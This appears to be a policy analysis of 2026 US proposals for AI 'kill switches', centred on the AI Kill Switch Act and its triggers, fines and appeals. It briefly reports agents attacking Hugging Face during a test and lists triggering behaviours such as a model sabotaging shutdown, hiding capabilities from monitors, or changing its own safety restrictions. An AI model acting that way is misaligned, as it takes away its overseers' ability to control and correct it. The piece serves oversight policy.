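Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argues that no American law guarantees that AI companies can shut down a system that malfunctions or escapes control, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require AI companies to be able to do so. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

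The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It exempts companies that offer the system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Homeland Security would have to write rules requiring the covered companies to be able to stop the system from running, cut off its users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut it down.

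The department could order a company to act after any of four kinds of incident:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights (the learned numbers that make up a model).

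Only the second requires harm to have occurred, so the government could act on a warning sign without waiting for a disaster. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days of learning about them.

Any order would have to be proportionate to the nature and urgency of the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where possible, and confirm that it had complied, which officials would then check. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The department would have five days to answer, and failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

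Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for breaking the emergency provisions. For a company that barely met the revenue test, $20 million would be about 15 times the system's daily revenue. For a company earning $50 billion a year from its system, it would be about 15% of daily revenue, so a very large company might find it cheaper to pay than to comply. The attorney general could also take the company to court.

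The bill's provisions on fallbacks are weaker, so it would do more to make a shutdown possible than to limit the disruption. The department would have to *consider* requiring graduated measures, such as slowing a system, disabling a capability, or moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether these measures might disrupt critical infrastructure. But the bill itself does not require a backup, and it places no duties on a bank or hospital that only uses a model. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a possible shutdown order raises concerns about business continuity.

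The bill also does not require companies to rehearse using their switches. A rehearsal might have revealed the fault in the automatic kill switch that failed in September 2026.

The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack on Hugging Face began in a test, so Anadolu Agency doubts that it would have triggered the emergency powers. The department could argue that the agents had left the test once they attacked an outside company, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. Even then, the bill might not have covered the research model mainly responsible, because it was not on sale. Much of the strongest evidence of 2026 came from tests, and the bill as written could prevent the department from acting on similar evidence.

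On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their leadership, wants it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January, after which he would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the next Congress, but President Trump has resisted measures that could hinder the industry, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports.

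### Other proposals to halt a model

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in every advanced model sold in the United States but let the companies decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to fast-track it, which requires unanimous consent. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected and proposed a committee to study the risks instead, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The Senate could still consider the bill in the ordinary way.

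The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies and letting officials limit how fast AI capabilities grow, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt models almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the cost of a shutdown doubled every year, it would be 2.8 times as high by then.

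The proposals differ in who could halt a model and how much evidence that would require. The table relies on WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) for the July version of the FRONTIER Act, and on CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* for Anthropic's draft.

| Proposal | Who could halt a model | Grounds | Status in early December 2026 |
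|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security secretary | One of four kinds of incident has happened | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | The company's own judgement | Fast-track request blocked |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce secretary | The model seems unacceptably dangerous | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The model lacks the approval it needs for release | Introduced in the Senate |
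| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced in July, since revised |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | Circulated privately |

Anthropic's draft would be the hardest to use on early warning signs, because officials would have to persuade a judge that a large and specific harm was about to happen. The Kill Switch Act requires only that an incident has occurred, which is easier to prove but prevents officials from acting on a forecast alone.

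### Harm from the switch itself

A kill switch could cause economic harm if a government used it by mistake or for political reasons. Paul fears that a broad mandate would cover search engines and medical software. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that governments are more likely to misuse the power than to use it to stop an emergency. He also expects companies to meet the legal minimum and then stop competing on safety.

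The Kill Switch Act partly addresses these objections. Its cost and revenue tests would exclude most medical software, and officials would have no direct access to companies' servers. A mistaken order could still last a week before the department had to answer an appeal. If shutting down all frontier models for a year cost 0.5% of that year's output, spread evenly, a mistaken shutdown of one week would cost the United States nearly $3 billion. The first week would probably cost more than the average week, although an order against one company should do less harm.

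Governments can issue heavy-handed orders even without a law. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that without a standard process the government falls back on blunt tools, as it did with Fable 5. Officials used export controls, though it is legally uncertain how these apply to hosted models, and one of Anthropic's customers sued. Rasser proposes an agency that could test security claims and order proportionate remedies, with safeguards against capture by industry. The agency could still make mistakes, but companies would know the procedure in advance.

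### Substitutes that share the fault

A fallback model is of little use if it has the same fault as the model it replaces. Anthropic tested eight models on the exploit task from the Fable 5 jailbreak, and all of them could do it. If a rival's model has a 60% chance of sharing a fault, switching to it avoids the fault only 40% of the time.

Whether an older model would be a safer fallback depends on what caused the fault. If the fault appears only in very capable models, an older one may not have it. If it comes from a training method that companies have used for years, the older model may share it but be less able to do harm. Testers could find out by running the same tests on both models before anyone needs to switch. If all recent models share the fault, the only safe fallbacks would be people and conventional software.

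### Models that nobody can recall

Downloadable models can make a shutdown less disruptive, but they can also make it harder to enforce. A bank with its own copy of one can keep working if its usual supplier has to withdraw a hosted model. But if the downloadable model is itself dangerous, no order to its developer can stop the copies on other people's computers. The Kill Switch Act requires the department to consider how companies release a model's weights when it defines which systems to cover, but released weights still could not be recalled, so governments would have to act before publication.

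The best downloadable models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, and many come from Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not learn from American models and methods. An American shutdown might delay equally capable Chinese models by roughly half a year to a year, but would not prevent them. The delay would be most useful if researchers used it to fix the fault or governments used it to reach an agreement.

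### Falling behind

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote on 30 November that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He does support slowing down. ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow AI development and probably keep some of its lead. If American companies released models six months later, for instance, Chinese companies would also have to wait longer to learn from them. This argument applies to slower development or later releases, but a country that withdrew all its frontier models would also be unable to use them, including in its army, while its rivals could still use theirs.

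Preparing for a shutdown carries much less risk of falling behind, because a country can build fallbacks while it keeps using AI. The fallbacks may also help it compete. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, judges countries by their gains from AI minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. On this measure, a country that recovers quickly from failures could overtake one that developed better AI first. Jackson supports this with scenarios, not data on real countries.

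### Fallbacks that encourage reliance

Firms may hand more work to AI if they know they can recover from its failure. A fallback that halves the loss on each task leaves a firm more dependent than before if the firm then gives AI more than twice as many tasks. In the simple model with a 10% threshold, a shutdown that costs 0.5% today and doubles in cost every two years becomes unaffordable in 8.6 years. If fallbacks cut the starting cost to 0.25% but caused it to double every 18 months, a shutdown would become unaffordable sooner, in 8.0 years.

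This tension also affects policies meant to be safe whatever happens. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to prepare for the risks of automated AI research without slowing the spread of existing AI, and ideally while speeding it up. They also recommend technologies that help society recover from disruption. But faster adoption would make a later shutdown more disruptive unless the means of recovery improved at least as quickly.

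More reliance on AI may still be worthwhile, since the extra use also brings benefits. The danger is that firms will rely on fallbacks that exist only on paper. A regulator could guard against this with a version of the adaptive speed limit, under which a hospital or power company would have to get through a rehearsed AI outage at its current level of use before giving AI more critical work.
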